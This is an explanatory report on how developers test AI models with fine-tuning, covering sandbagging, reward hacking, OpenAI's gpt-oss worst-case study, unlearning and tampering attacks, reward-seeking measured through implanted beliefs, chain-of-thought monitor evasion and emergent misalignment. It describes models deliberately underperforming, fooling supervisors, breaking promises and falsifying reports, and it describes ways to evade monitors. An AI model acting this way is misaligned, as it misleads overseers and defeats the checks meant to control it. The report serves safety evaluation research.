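RL failed in two ways. With a weak supervisor, the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor, so its reward rose while its accuracy didn't. Researchers call this reward hacking. With the ten verified examples, the model couldn't earn reward for wrong answers, but it never produced the correct answers that RL needed to reinforce.

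RL had nothing to reinforce in a model that was right at least 10 per cent of the time, possibly because the correct answers were concentrated on a few questions. If a model always gets one question right and nine others wrong, its average score is 10 per cent, but its reward never varies between attempts at the same question, so the gradient is zero for all ten.

Combining SFT and RL worked because they fix different problems. SFT on the supervisor's answers stopped the model from answering wrongly on purpose, even though many of those answers were poor. The model then produced some correct answers during RL, which reinforced them. On Olympiad mathematics with the very weak supervisor, recovery rose from 40 per cent after SFT to 88 per cent after both stages. SFT could also weaken a model's ability to fool its supervisor. The red team built one model that had already learned to fool its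 supervisor, and the two-stage method still worked on it.

The method depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. When Ryd and colleagues gave the model clues about which phase it was in, recovery with the very weak supervisor fell from 88 to 36 per cent on mathematics and from 99 to 60 per cent on science. In some runs, SFT reduced the sandbagging and RL then partly restored it. The model learned to answer correctly in training but kept its ability to sandbag in deployment. The Decoder concludes that the two environments need matching prompts, system settings and context, which may be difficult to achieve with a model that is already good at recognising tests.

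These results look much worse for RL than Greenblatt and Roger's. The quality of the scores probably explains part of the difference, since a broken program fails its tests however convincing it looks. The models also differed. Greenblatt and Roger's imitated weaker models that were trying to answer, while Ryd and colleagues' deliberately gave wrong answers. Both studies used artificial sandbaggers and short tasks. Over a long project, a model would have many more chances to make a subtle error that looked like an honest mistake, and the supervisor would have to find it.

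### When a failed run limits what a model can do

A failed training run is good evidence that a model lacks a skill only if the same run would probably have succeeded on a model that has it. Redwood Research divides this condition into two parts. The training signal has to penalize underperformance, and training on that signal has to remove the underperformance.

If a scorer can't tell a competent answer from a poor one, the reward difference R_c − R_p in the RL gradient is zero, and RL has no effect however often the model succeeds. If poor answers look more convincing to the scorer, the difference is negative and RL makes the model worse. An evaluator can check a scorer by giving it answers of known quality, including some with subtle mistakes. This check can't cover tasks so hard that no one can establish the quality of an answer.

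People can extend that limit by working slowly. Redwood Research points out that a person can spend a week writing or evaluating something that a model produces in five minutes. At one week each, the ten verified answers in Ryd and colleagues' experiments would take ten person-weeks. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model could spend that much time. In those experiments, SFT on ten correct answers did almost as well as the two-stage method.

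The demonstrations may be good but too few. Redwood Research expects that training away sandbagging takes few examples, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, like "do not refuse". Other causes of underperformance could need far more, and expert demonstrations are expensive. The evaluator can test for this fairly directly by adding demonstrations and checking whether the score rises, and by trying the same number on a locked copy of the model, as described earlier. A small remaining weakness is harder to rule out. If a model sandbags on only a handful of the tasks in a large training set, the average loss barely changes, and training may not remove the sandbagging.

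A model might also learn to predict good demonstrations without learning to write good answers. Redwood Research describes how a model that recognises its own writing could continue an expert's text competently but perform badly whenever it detected that it had written the preceding text. Evaluators can look for a growing gap between how well the model predicts demonstrations and how well it answers on its own. They can also insert human-written passages into the model's answers at irregular points, so that the model can't easily predict which kind of text comes next.

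Human demonstrations may teach a model a worse method than the one it would otherwise use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training an agent to work like the experts could remove a strategy that suits it. The problem may grow if future models reason in unusual English or in internal numbers that nobody can read. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* raises this possibility as an obstacle to ordinary SFT.

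Evaluators can check part of this by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original under its best prompt and tools, and by running RL with a reliable scorer and no human examples. If either the prompted original or the RL-trained model does better than the SFT model, the demonstrations were limiting performance. If neither does, the model may still have a better strategy that nobody has found. Redwood Research suggests having people, or a model trained to imitate them, propose strategies for the model to try during RL, and separately checking that it really tries them. This would deal with the most obvious cases of a model avoiding good strategies. It wouldn't find strategies that no person would think of, and there may be many of these for a task like hiding messages in ordinary text.

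Skills that a model acquires only in context are the hardest to test. Suppose a model works on one company's software for a month and gets better as it learns how the code fits together. Its developer may have trained it only on tasks lasting a few days, and the ability to keep learning for a month may have generalised from those. A short fine-tuning run wouldn't bring this ability out, and a longer one might not work either. Redwood Research is mainly concerned here with models that carry an internal state from step to step, because training them over very long sequences is known to be unreliable.

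Tests on locked models don't help with a skill like month-long learning, because researchers may have no way of getting a model to show its best at it. An evaluator can measure improvement over an hour, a day and a week and extrapolate, but the curve would be misleading if the model held back at every length. One practical response is for the developer to reset deployed models before they run for longer than the evaluator was able to test.

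## How developers estimate worst-case capability by fine-tuning

A developer can reset, restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. The developer loses those options when it publishes the weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then keep a copy and train it further. That training can remove refusals and might add skill, so the developer needs to know how capable the model would be after a determined person trained it to do harm.

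Developers haven't always used fine-tuning to estimate a model's worst-case capability. Meta's reported safety tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3 didn't include any attempt to retrain the models, as Che, Casper and colleagues note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). A developer that does run such tests has to decide what kind of attacker to imitate.

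### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model with about 117 billion weights. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained it to be as capable as they could make it in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

OpenAI wanted to know whether such training could bring the model to the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also wanted to know whether releasing the model would add much to what people could already do with other open models. The study left out the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because the model was far below High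 in it and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

The imagined attacker had technical skill, good infrastructure for RL, the ability to collect specialist data, and perhaps several million dollars to spend on computation. They could train gpt-oss much further but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own RL methods.

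The developers made one version by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, some of it aimed at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles in which the solver breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

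The biology results, which also appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), varied a lot by test:

| Biology test | Human score for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Higher; the released version scored 0 because it refused |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Higher |
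| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Higher |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 42% (median expert) | Lower |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Lower |

Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. OpenAI's closed model o3 beat the fine-tuned model on all of the study's main biology tests except practical knowledge, where o3 scored one point lower. On four other tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average.

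OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that did no better than o3 was probably below High too. That argument depends on the judgement about o3, which was close. METR (2025) points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was the test on published protocols, so the judgement depended heavily on that test. It has 108 questions, and with one attempt at each, a score near 45 per cent would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

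The training barely helped in cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 was still three points ahead. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues also tried SFT on a stronger internal model's successful attempts, and had gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four points.

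Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75 per cent of the professional puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. That many tries could be practical for someone searching a private copy of open-source code for flaws, but an intruder on a live network would probably attract attention long before then.

Many of the failures had little to do with hacking, as the model waited on slow commands, had trouble with its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early. These problems may not have been easy to fix, since OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to use tools. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolding was simple, and more elaborate scaffolding has helped in other studies.

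To judge what the release would add, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these came close to gpt-oss. They had fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so the comparison probably made it look more dangerous relative to the others than it was, an error in the safer direction. They concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities available to the public but wouldn't advance them significantly. OpenAI's internal safety group agreed that the model hadn't reached High in either field, and OpenAI published the weights.

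Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing each release with existing models. If every new open model scores three points above the best one before it, no single release looks important, but five of them add 15 points. A developer therefore also needs a limit that doesn't move when competitors release better models.

### What the reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the study before the release. The reviewers received an early draft, details of the training data, and a one-hour session with the study's researchers. METR also read transcripts from an earlier trial of the method on o4-mini, another OpenAI model. OpenAI limited METR to suggestions that concerned dangerous capabilities and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days.

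The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. It added training data on correcting protocols and a new test built from protocols that had never been online. It replaced an outdated virology test and reported refusals separately from real failures. It also reran the test on published protocols, because an earlier version had overestimated performance.

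OpenAI turned down three urgent suggestions. It did not let the model choose among several answers on every test because it expected this to add little. It kept the test on published protocols, despite the criticism that it was unrealistic, because it thought the test measured something no other test did. It also declined to estimate how far open models could help with requests that closed models refuse. OpenAI said closed models rarely refused the harmless questions in most of its tests, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

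METR had made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. They probably differ on METR's request for clear criteria for the High level, which METR considered only partly met. OpenAI first answered that it decides by weighing test results, threat models and safeguards. It later told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. Without that information, an outsider can check how well OpenAI elicited a score but not whether the score should have stopped the release.

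METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published review. METR says this didn't alter its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

None of the reviewers repeated the training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that such large experiments need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. An outside attempt would probably have fallen short of the worst case, so OpenAI thought the reviewers' time was better spent assessing its methods and evidence.

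This division of labour was reasonable for a review that lasted a few weeks, and the reviewers found faults that OpenAI could fix. But a reviewer who only reads about a training run can't tell whether a different run would have worked better. Once the weights were public, anyone could try to beat OpenAI's result, but by then OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model.

### Knowledge that developers leave out

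A developer can also try to limit the worst case by removing dangerous material from the pretraining data. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of some other biological data. To look for an effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but whose biological data hadn't been halved. The two did about equally well on biology. This suggests that the halving did little to make the model safer, but also that an attacker wouldn't gain much by putting the data back.

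In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on a different kind of model, Evo 2, which learns from genetic sequences much as a language model learns from text. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and other organisms with complex cells from the training data. The team, from Scale AI, Princeton University, SecureBio and other organisations, fine-tuned the version with 7 billion weights on some of the missing viruses and tested it on others.

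They measured how well the model predicted each sequence. When the test virus was a different species from the same genus as the training viruses, the model took 50 training steps to predict it as well as it predicted the harmless sequences from its original training data. This took 0.72 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, and would cost about $1.44 at an illustrative price of $2 an hour.

The ability transferred much less well between genera. In one virus family, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning improved the measure by about 20 per cent, but it remained worse than for harmless sequences. In another family, even 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement. An attacker may therefore need training data fairly close to the virus of interest, and filtering offers more protection where such data is scarce.

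Wei and colleagues also tested whether the model could rank mutations by their effect on a virus. They compared its ranking with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 0 for an unrelated ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Fine-tuning for 28.9 H100-hours, or about $60 at the same price, raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. The model's developers had filtered out these viruses, but its score after fine-tuning was close to that of a protein model trained without such filtering.

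Evo 2 may have had some of this ability before fine-tuning. Without changing its weights, Wei and colleagues trained a linear predictor on its internal activations, using several thousand measured mutations, and the predictor reached 0.159. The same method reached about 0.10 with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with no special training on genetic sequences, judging by the 52.8 per cent advantage they report for Evo 2. Much of the predictor's success must therefore have come from the measured mutations rather than from anything specific to Evo 2.

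A correlation of 0.164 is also low in absolute terms. Its square is about 0.03, so the model's ranking accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the measured ranking. Wei and colleagues tested only one filtered model. They call the ability modest and say their findings don't show a real-world threat.

Filtering has sometimes held up better in language models, even against hostile fine-tuning, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered language models, suggests that filtering combined with circuit breaking could be a key part of managing the risks of open weights. A developer can't assume that either result applies to a new model, so it has to fine-tune the filtered model on the kind of data an attacker could get and measure how much of the capability returns.

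### Tampering as a way to predict other attacks

Fine-tuning is one form of model tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activations to elicit a behaviour. Che and colleagues asked whether tampering could also help evaluate the risks of a model that outsiders can only prompt. Testers can't try every possible prompt, so the worst behaviour they find may be far from the worst that prompting could produce. If tampering reliably elicits behaviour at least as bad as any prompt could, it could provide a cautious estimate of that worst case.

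They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and eight methods of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case hazardous biology. Saving several versions from each method gave them 65 models. They attacked each one with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, then tested it on multiple-choice questions where guessing would score about 25 per cent. Four of the methods show the range:

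| Unlearning method | Score before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

After unlearning, most of the models appeared to have almost no knowledge of the subject. Fine-tuning on at most 128 examples, for no more than 16 steps, recovered over 30 percentage points for every method that left the model otherwise useful. So little training seems unlikely to have taught that much biology from nothing. The last method in the table resisted fine-tuning best, but its models often had trouble producing fluent text.

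Representation rerouting is a form of circuit breaking, which resisted fine-tuning in Le and colleagues' password-locked models. Fine-tuning overcame it easily here. The models, data and training all differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they are another reason to test a defence on the model it is meant to protect.

Che and colleagues then compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks on each model with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. For a harder check, the UK AI Security Institute supplied a prompt attack that the rest of the team hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

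Milder kinds of tampering were better for ranking the models. Fine-tuning on unrelated text and removing some of the weights both tended to work best on the models that were also weakest against prompts. When Che and colleagues used four other attacks to predict how well the most successful prompt attack would work, including tampering gave a small but useful improvement, raising the correlation between prediction and result from 0.77 to 0.83.

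An estimate from fine-tuning can also be much too high for a closed model. With representation rerouting, the best prompt attack reached 28 per cent and the best tampering attack reached 66 per cent. If outsiders can't train the model, the higher figure may greatly exaggerate what they could get it to do, and a developer relying on it might restrict a fairly safe model. If someone steals the weights, though, 66 per cent is the better estimate.

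All 65 models descend from one small Llama model, so they aren't independent tests. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, but that was too few to show whether tampering could reliably predict which models would be vulnerable to prompt-based attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks and defences in one set of tools, which should make it easier to repeat such comparisons on other models. It also measures general ability after each attack, since a model that complies with every request but writes nonsense poses little danger.

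### Closed models

OpenAI has described less intensive training for its closed models than for gpt-oss. It has used the same kind of RL to produce helpful-only versions, including one of ChatGPT agent. Specialists tried complete biological scenarios on helpful-only versions of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 for OpenAI, which also gave models with and without safety measures to outside testers in biology and cybersecurity. These steps deal with refusals, but unlike the gpt-oss study, they don't include training the model on the dangerous subject itself. Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 did include some training of that kind.

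The lighter approach makes sense if customers can't train the model and the model isn't holding back on particular tests. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI is supposed to consider both the evaluation scores and how robust the evaluation methods were.

Elicitation matters less once a model has clearly crossed a threshold, because fine-tuning might show that the model can do more but couldn't overturn the result. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

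The lower classifications are less certain, because better elicitation could change them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings on the two models. Both met Critical in cybersecurity, but OpenAI rated them High in biology and judged that Sol, unlike Astra, fell short of High in AI self-improvement. Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and thezvi worries about sandbagging on the biology tests. Fine-tuning on related biology tasks would check for sandbagging more directly than testing a helpful-only version.

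### Could a real attacker do better?

Wallace and colleagues had limited training data, simple scaffolding and little time. They think further pretraining on the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out might add more than their RL did, despite the discouraging comparison with o4-mini. If a government or large company spent a year on the problem and hired better specialists, the gpt-oss scores would be too low to represent the worst case.

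The usual reply is that very few attackers have training methods like OpenAI's, and those who do may not need gpt-oss. A government that could improve on OpenAI's work could perhaps train its own model or use a stronger one. The attackers who matter most for the estimate are therefore those who could beat OpenAI's fine-tuning but couldn't build a comparable model, and there may be few of them.

This reply is convincing about RL technique but less convincing about money and data. The original training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, which is within the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues gave their attacker. The assumption that such an attacker couldn't start from scratch must therefore rest mainly on expertise, data and the cost of failed experiments, which this figure excludes. In biology, a specialist with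 a private collection of laboratory results might also have better training data than OpenAI.

The person who misuses the model also doesn't have to be the one who trained it. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. A novice with no machine learning skills could then download them. OpenAI's definition of the attacker excluded this case, and METR wasn't asked to assess it. This seems one of the likelier ways for the estimate to fail, since the start-up would have a good commercial reason to do the work and wouldn't need to intend any harm.

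An estimate also becomes outdated, because people can later train an open model on the outputs of stronger models that didn't exist when the developer tested it. The comparison with other models can become outdated even faster. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, and they made its release look less significant than it had a few weeks earlier. The developer can repeat the study, but once the weights are public, it can use a worse result only to warn people and guide its next release.

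## Using fine-tuning to test safety properties

Evaluators also want to know what a model tends to do, for example whether it will lie to finish a task. Fine-tuning is much harder to interpret here. Write θ for a model's weights and Δ for a small change that training makes to them. The two questions are then:

capability ≈ the highest score(θ + Δ) over all the small changes Δ that an evaluator can find

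propensity = rate(θ)

A single successful run sets a lower bound on the model's highest achievable score. If a model writes working attack software after training on 20 examples, that skill was within the original model's reach. But rate(θ) is how often the untuned model misbehaves in particular circumstances, and training changes θ. If a model lies in 60 per cent of conversations after training on 20 lies, the evaluator has learned that 20 lies are enough to make it lie often, but the original model might never have lied.

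The obvious alternative is to watch the untuned model, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in one.

### Which tests can evaluators trust?

In 2023, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger sorted evaluations by what an evaluator must assume in order to trust them:

| Evaluation | Assumption | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the model without training it | The model doesn't game evaluations | Capability and propensity |
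| Train the model on the task with RL, then test it | The model doesn't avoid the behaviour that training would reward | Mainly capability |
| Train the model with SFT on examples drawn from the same pool as the test, then test it | The model can't influence how training changes it | Mainly capability |
| Examine how the model works internally | Not yet known | Possibly both |

Observation is the weakest method because nothing penalises a model for gaming the test. Hubinger argues that a cautious model would have an advantage over its evaluator because it could assume that every situation was a test until it saw something no evaluator could fake. One example is the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model could check the factors with one multiplication. A model that waited for a signal this rare would have very few chances to do harm,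 so the realistic danger is a model that acts on weaker evidence.

RL penalises deliberate failure only if the model sometimes succeeds. Training on demonstrations can usually produce the first successes, but Hubinger describes a case where it might not. An evaluator wants to train a model to find signs of deception in its own network, but has demonstrations of this only from other models. A deceptive model could infer that nobody had yet detected its own kind of deception, and deliberately fail to detect it. The evaluator might then mistake this failure for evidence that the model is honest.

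SFT avoids this problem because the evaluator fixes the training examples in advance. The remaining risk is gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. For example, a model might commit to failing badly at the training task if it noticed that its goal had changed, so that training would steer away from changing the goal. Hubinger thought this would be very difficult because the model would have to predict how changes to its weights would alter its thinking. He expected SFT tests to be trustworthy until models were well beyond human ability, except perhaps for models that can edit their own weights or store commitments in a database. Redwood Research worries more about the ordinary failures described earlier, such as demonstrations that suit people better than models.

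The tests that Hubinger trusted most are therefore poor tests of propensity. Training a model to copy itself to other servers shows whether it can do so, but not whether it would. He thought developers could accept this limitation for a while, because most models at the time couldn't have caused a catastrophe even if they had tried. That reasoning is less reassuring now that OpenAI has rated a model Critical in cybersecurity. Researchers have since found some indirect ways to learn about propensities from fine-tuning.

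### Changing what a model believes

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, examines whether a model does what it thinks its grader rewards, even if its developer wants something else. The team calls this tendency reward-seeking. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. When it rewards what the developer wants, an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave identically, so observation alone can't tell them apart.

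An evaluator could put a claim about the grader in the prompt, but a capable model may suspect a trick. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training, using a method called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF):

1. They describe a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python.
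2. A language model expands the description into about 4,600 news articles, memos, papers and other documents, or some 10 million tokens.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents.
4. They give the copy ordinary programming tasks and count how often it uses list comprehensions.

The documents describe only what the grader rewards. If they also described AI models obeying the grader, the copy might simply imitate them.

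A single belief isn't enough, though. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a model might use comprehensions because it infers that users like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and started using them.

The solution was to train two copies on opposite worlds. In one, the grader wants comprehensions and the leadership wants ordinary loops. In the other, they want the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

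grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and the leadership doesn't − rate when the leadership wants them and the grader doesn't

OpenAI supplied four checkpoints from an RL run for its o3 model, and the team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding habits and six pairs of authorities. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew over the run, while the balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

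The most striking result concerns honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, and can then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one rewarding task completion and the other honesty. The copies broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty |
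|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to 87 per cent before SDF, so the second row does not show that training raised lying from 9 to 87 per cent. The large change was the drop to 9 per cent, which came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

A rough calculation shows why the rate can stay near the baseline even if both beliefs matter. Suppose that each set of documents changes the log-odds of breaking the promise by a shared amount s, plus or minus an amount k that depends on the belief:

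log-odds = baseline + s ± k

In log-odds, 87 per cent is about 1.9 and 9 per cent is about −2.3. If the baseline is also 1.9, the shared effect s is −2.1 and k is 2.1. The two cancel when the grader rewards task completion, so the rate appears unchanged. Højmark and colleagues suspect a shared effect because all the documents discuss honesty, which may make the model think about it more. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below the baseline.

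Subtracting one condition from the other removes the shared effect, s, and leaves 2k, which is about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.75 for the early one. The belief about the grader therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in the run, compared with 2 early on. The subtraction works only to the extent that the shared effect is the same in both copies. A second test, in which a model can avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

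To check the method, the team trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to please either the user, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please the user seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version. That is plausible, but a method biased towards the grader could produce the same error. Stronger support comes from two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on programming tests. This training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, which Redwood Research had also judged less committed to cheating.

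The checkpoints came from a single RL run and had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The margins of error for the honesty results cover chance variation in about 300 answers, but not variation between fine-tuning runs. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, because the team had to revise its documents and training many times before the models used their new beliefs reliably, and in some environments the models still rarely recalled them.

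SDF could also change more than the intended belief. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses whether models learn to misbehave from reading about AI systems that misbehave. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the tuned and original models on a broad set of unrelated tasks, which would have helped detect unintended changes. They doubt that SDF will keep working if future models can tell that someone has implanted a belief.

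### Checking whether good behaviour lasts

A persistence test checks whether a model's good behaviour survives further, unrelated training. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue that certifying a model requires looking beyond its answers, for instance at how it behaves after an update. Two models with different weights can pass every test in the same way and still respond differently to the same training.

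The evaluator measures how often the model misbehaves, trains it on harmless material, and measures again at regular intervals during the training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a test like this, in which models pretrained on different mixes of material were trained further on ordinary Python help. Whatever the mix, each model's rate of misbehavior generally stayed about the same throughout this further training.

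However, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the models from all four of the study's pretraining mixes, including the best-behaved one, misbehaved broadly after a different kind of narrow fine-tuning. A model can therefore pass a persistence test with one fine-tuning dataset and fail with another.

A model can also become less safe without getting worse at its ordinary work. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark that scores safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness together, found that harmful behaviour often returned after harmless fine-tuning while quality held steady or improved. An evaluator who checked only whether the fine-tuning had worked would miss the harmful behaviour.

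Comparing two ways of making a model safe requires models with the same starting point and amount of training. In June 2026, OpenAI added a small share of examples of "beneficial traits" to an otherwise realistic RL mixture and compared the result with models given the same amount of RL without those examples. Harmful fine-tuning eroded the traits less in the model trained on them, according to a summary by gentic.news. If the comparison models had received less RL, the extra resistance could have come from longer training.

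If good behaviour disappears during a persistence test, it may have been fragile, or the supposedly harmless data may have taught the model a new bad habit. For example, a thousand demonstrations of an assistant always complying may teach the model to comply with harmful requests too. If the behaviour survives, the model may still be behaving well for the wrong reason. A model that was honest because it believed its grader rewarded honesty could stay honest through any amount of training on Python code, as long as it kept that belief. The contrastive method would be a better test for this model.

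### Testing an ability that a safeguard depends on

Some safeguards work only if a model lacks a particular ability. For example, a developer might monitor a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and stop the model if it starts planning to escape from its server. This works if the model can't plan an escape without writing the plan in a form the developer can understand. A fine-tuning result is much easier to interpret in this case because the question is whether the model has a capability.

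*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes using this idea in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer would have to show that the model can't do dangerous tasks without written reasoning, and that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that made them possible. The argument doesn't require the written reasoning to be a complete or accurate record of how the model thinks.

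To test for the first part, the evaluator runs an ordinary test of dangerous capabilities but stops the model from writing intermediate steps. Even without a separate space for reasoning, the model can reason in its answer, so the evaluator might accept only a single letter, or code without comments.

The evaluator then has to elicit the model's best performance under these restrictions. Even meaningless filler text can help a model, since each extra token gives it more computation. Schulz suggests training the model on the tasks with only filler in place of reasoning. The evaluator can also collect correct answers that the model reached by reasoning, delete the reasoning, and fine-tune the model on the questions and answers alone. If the model can't learn to answer this way, it probably needs to reason in writing.

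Schulz proposes SFT because it gives the model less opportunity to underperform on purpose, which is also why Hubinger trusted it more than prompting or RL. Prompt-only studies such as *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) can't rule out that models are capable of hidden reasoning, because training might elicit more than prompts do.

Schulz hypothesizes that current reasoning models can't hide a capability from fine-tuning, though he says this needs testing. The circuit-broken models described earlier give reason for caution, since standard fine-tuning failed to unlock some of them.

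The second part of the safety case is harder to test. According to Schulz, experiments have shown that enough RL against a monitor can teach a model to evade it completely, but the evaluator needs to know whether the model can already do so. Schulz suggests fine-tuning the model on successful evasions in one subject, then in another, and comparing how many examples each takes. If the first subject takes 400 examples and the second takes 80, the model probably learned the general skill in the first and reused it in the second. If both take 80, it may have had the skill from the start. The evaluator would also reverse the order in case one subject is easier. Schulz hasn't tested the method.

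Redwood Research similarly proposes measuring how well a model can evade detection before deciding how much to trust a safety audit that found nothing wrong. If the model still can't fool the auditors after fine-tuning on examples of how to do so, a clean audit deserves more trust. This test gives the evaluator some evidence of how visible deception would be, but it doesn't measure the model's propensity to deceive.

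### When training changes what it is meant to measure

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws. The model's replies to unrelated questions then included talk of harming people and taking over the world, although the training data contained no such talk. They called this emergent misalignment. It is a serious problem for evaluators, because if they train a model to write attack software to see whether it can, and then ask the same copy about its goals, the answers may be a side effect of the training.

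The effect is real, but many models do not show it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of fine-tuning on code in general. They also repeated the training with a second random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three more did so with one seed.

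Llama-3.1-70B was one of those three. On a ten-point alignment scale, the copy trained on insecure code scored 2.06 points below the control on one seed, a statistically significant drop, but only 0.99 points below it on the other, which was not significant. Two evaluators who each ran the experiment once could therefore have disagreed about whether the training had a significant effect.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the test questions and the training data. In the original study, the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions chosen for their interesting answers, but 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance. A model that stays aligned after training on one narrow dataset may still become misaligned after training on another. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial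 data raised its misalignment rate from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

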